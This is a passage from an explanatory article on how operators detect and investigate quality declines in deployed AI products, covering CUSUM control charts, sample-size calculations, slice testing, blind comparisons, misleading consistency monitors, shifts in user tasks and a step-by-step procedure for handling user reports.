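Factories have long dealt with this problem with control charts, which track a measurement over time and set limits based on its ordinary variation. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is suited to detecting small, lasting drops because it adds up shortfalls instead of judging each day alone. Suppose a product usually scores 80 on a daily set of tasks, with a standard deviation of 2. Each day the operator adds the shortfall from 80 to a running total, subtracts an allowance of 1, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds 8.

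| Day | Score | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 77 | 0 + 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 78 | 2 + 2 − 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 76 | 3 + 4 − 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 77 | 6 + 3 − 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 77 | 8 + 3 − 1 | 10, alarm |

None of these scores is more than two standard deviations below normal, so a rule applied to each day separately might flag none of them. If the scores follow a bell curve and the product does not change, these settings give a false alarm about once every 336 days.

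The operator should check a detector's false-alarm rate on many periods when nothing was wrong, because a few prove little. If the detector raises no alarm in *n* fault-free runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) (Şenol, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*). After 12 runs without an alarm, that limit is still 22%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 such runs.

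Şenol also calculates the smallest drop that a simple threshold on recent results can detect. For a system that usually succeeds 80% of the time, with a window of 20 results, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the success rate has to fall by about 24 points. Pooling results from six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. The limits are higher if the operator corrects for checking the chart repeatedly. A single user will therefore have trouble proving a real but modest decline from their own results.

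### Faults too narrow for an average

Suppose that a product succeeds on 80% of requests, and a fault cuts this to 50% for 0.8% of them, a share as small as that of the first Claude fault in August 2025. The overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.76%. To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each version needs about this many trials:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

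Detecting the drop takes about 440,000 trials per version using the overall average, but about 36 using only the affected requests. The average needs far more because it dilutes a 30-point drop to a quarter of a point, and the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the drop.

An operator who does not know where to look could test many slices of the traffic separately, such as each language, customer plan and type of server. Testing 100 slices at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 solves this and raises the number of trials needed in each slice only from 36 to about 85. It is harder to make sure the right slice is on the list, and complaints help with that.

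Suppose 30 of 40 people who complained had returned to an old session after a break, but only 20% of all sessions are resumed this way. If breaks were unrelated to the complaints, about eight of the 40 would have done so. The engineers can now test whether quality fell in resumed sessions. They should use new data, because the complaints that suggested this pattern would naturally appear to confirm it. People who resume old sessions may also have longer and harder projects, so the engineers need to compare the old and new versions of the product on resumed sessions only.

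Rare faults also require tests that can detect them. After its faults in 2025, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It then developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its systems from broken ones, and said it would continuously test quality on the systems that serve customers, where the routing error had occurred.

### When nobody saved the right thing

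All these methods assume that someone kept the old answers, the old version or a record of verdicts, and that the test measures the quality that users think has declined. Often neither assumption holds. For example, a user may say that a chatbot has become less warm when every saved task is a mathematics problem.

The investigator can start by looking for old answers in users' emails, documents and code. Users usually keep the good ones, so these make the old product look better than it was, but they can still show what the user means. The investigator can then give the person who complained twelve pairs, each with one old and one new answer, and ask which is the old one. Someone who is guessing will get ten or more right only about 2% of the time. If the person succeeds, there is a real difference to look for, and other judges can try to describe it. Failure is much weaker evidence that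 there is no difference, because someone who could tell the versions apart 70% of the time would get ten or more right in only a quarter of such tests.

If no old answers were saved, they cannot be recovered. The operator can start saving a random sample today to help with the next complaint, though it will not settle this one.

### When the monitors stay steady

Many operators cannot check whether every answer is correct, so they watch signs that are easier to measure, such as whether a model gives similar answers when asked the same question again. These signs can stay steady or even improve while accuracy collapses.

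Şenol gave three models 100-turn conversations about tasks such as tracking the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported an event and asked a question with one exact answer. When GPT-4o-mini could see the whole conversation, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same turns, a measure of how alike its repeated answers were rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a measure of how logically consistent its reasoning was fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. This is probably because once the model has a wrong total, it can reason neatly and repeatedly from it.

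When a correct summary of the current stock replaced the conversation, the same model answered 65% of questions correctly over turns 21 to 100, so the questions had not become impossible. The models are smaller or older than today's best, and their accuracy may fall later or less steeply on other tasks. But the monitors failed for a reason that applies more widely, which is that agreement between answers is not evidence that they are right.

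Şenol's automatic alarms also failed because the decline began in the first few turns, so it became part of the normal period they used for comparison. An operator who sets up monitoring after complaints have begun may also include the decline in the normal period. Operators can avoid both problems by regularly sampling tasks with known answers and using a reference period that someone has checked for faults.

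### When the tasks or the needs have changed

A model's average success rate can fall because people give it different tasks. Suppose a model completes 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 30% to 50% of the total, its success rate drops from 81% to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Real requests do shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They tested models on requests from one period, place or user group, and compared models trained on requests from that same source with models trained on requests from a different one. A separate language model judged the answers. The models trained on requests from a different source lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the difference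 was in user group. One small model trained on early requests lost 53% of comparisons on requests from a few months later, won about 30% and tied the rest.

The study shows how a product can do worse when new kinds of users arrive, even if nobody changes it. The size of the effect probably does not carry over to large general models, because the study used small ones and measured their performance against a better-matched rival rather than user satisfaction. To tell whether the tasks or the product changed, the operator can run the old and new versions on both old and recent tasks. If both versions do equally well on the old tasks and equally badly on the recent ones, the tasks have changed.

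People's needs can also rise. A translation tool that was good enough for menus may not be good enough for contracts, and a customer who complains about that is right. Subtracting the fall in a frozen reference's score would remove this complaint along with any change of mood. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both a measure at a fixed standard and a measure at the current one. In the earlier example, the current measure is 76%, the share of answers that people accept today, and the fixed-standard measure is 81%, the original 83% minus the 2 points that the references do not explain. Engineers need the 81% to decide whether an update broke something, while the 76% is the figure to use when deciding what to build next or whether customers are about to leave.

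### Handling a report

The order of steps below puts cheap checks first, along with those that lose value if they wait.

1. Save the evidence. Keep the user's own words, the session if the user agrees, the time, and the exact versions of the model and the harness. Servers and settings may change within hours.
2. Ask what the user saw, when it began and what they were doing. Leave questions about the cause until later. Ask the same questions of some users who have not complained.
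3. Compare the starting date with a list of every recent change, including routine ones to servers, instructions and default settings. Anthropic had no clear way to make this comparison in August 2025. Search for the symptom as well if it is specific enough.
4. Try to reproduce the fault by the user's own route, with the same plan, program and kind of session, and repeat the attempt several times.
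5. Run saved tasks from the affected slice on the old and current versions. Decide beforehand how large a drop would matter and how many trials could detect it. Where people must judge, use blind pairs, a separate question about acceptability, and frozen references.
6. If a fault could do serious harm, do not wait for the result. Offer affected users the old version, and if they agree to a trial, choose at random who gets it first, without telling them which version they have. This protects some users at once, and the difference between the groups is good evidence about whether the new version is to blame.
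7. Before accepting a negative result, run the test on a version with a deliberate fault like the one the user describes. A test that cannot detect a known fault says nothing about an unknown one.
8. Tell the person who reported the problem what the test covered, and record the result even if it found nothing.

A negative result needs the most detailed record, because the next person to read it may be investigating the same complaint. Here is a made-up example for a coding assistant.

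| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Report | The assistant forgets earlier decisions, since about 26 March |
| Versions compared | Program and model of 20 March, program and model of 2 April |
| Test | 500 saved tasks on each version, in new sessions |
| Result | 80.2% success on the old version, 79.4% on the new one |
| Smallest drop the test would detect | About 7.5 points, with 80% power |
| Deliberate fault | Detected: a version that skipped reading files scored 66% |
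| Not tested | Sessions that a user resumed after a break |
| Reasons to reopen | Three more reports of forgetting, or any report that mentions a resumed session |

The conclusion in this record should be "no drop of 7.5 points or more in new sessions". An engineer who read only "no problem found" a month later would have no reason to try a resumed session.
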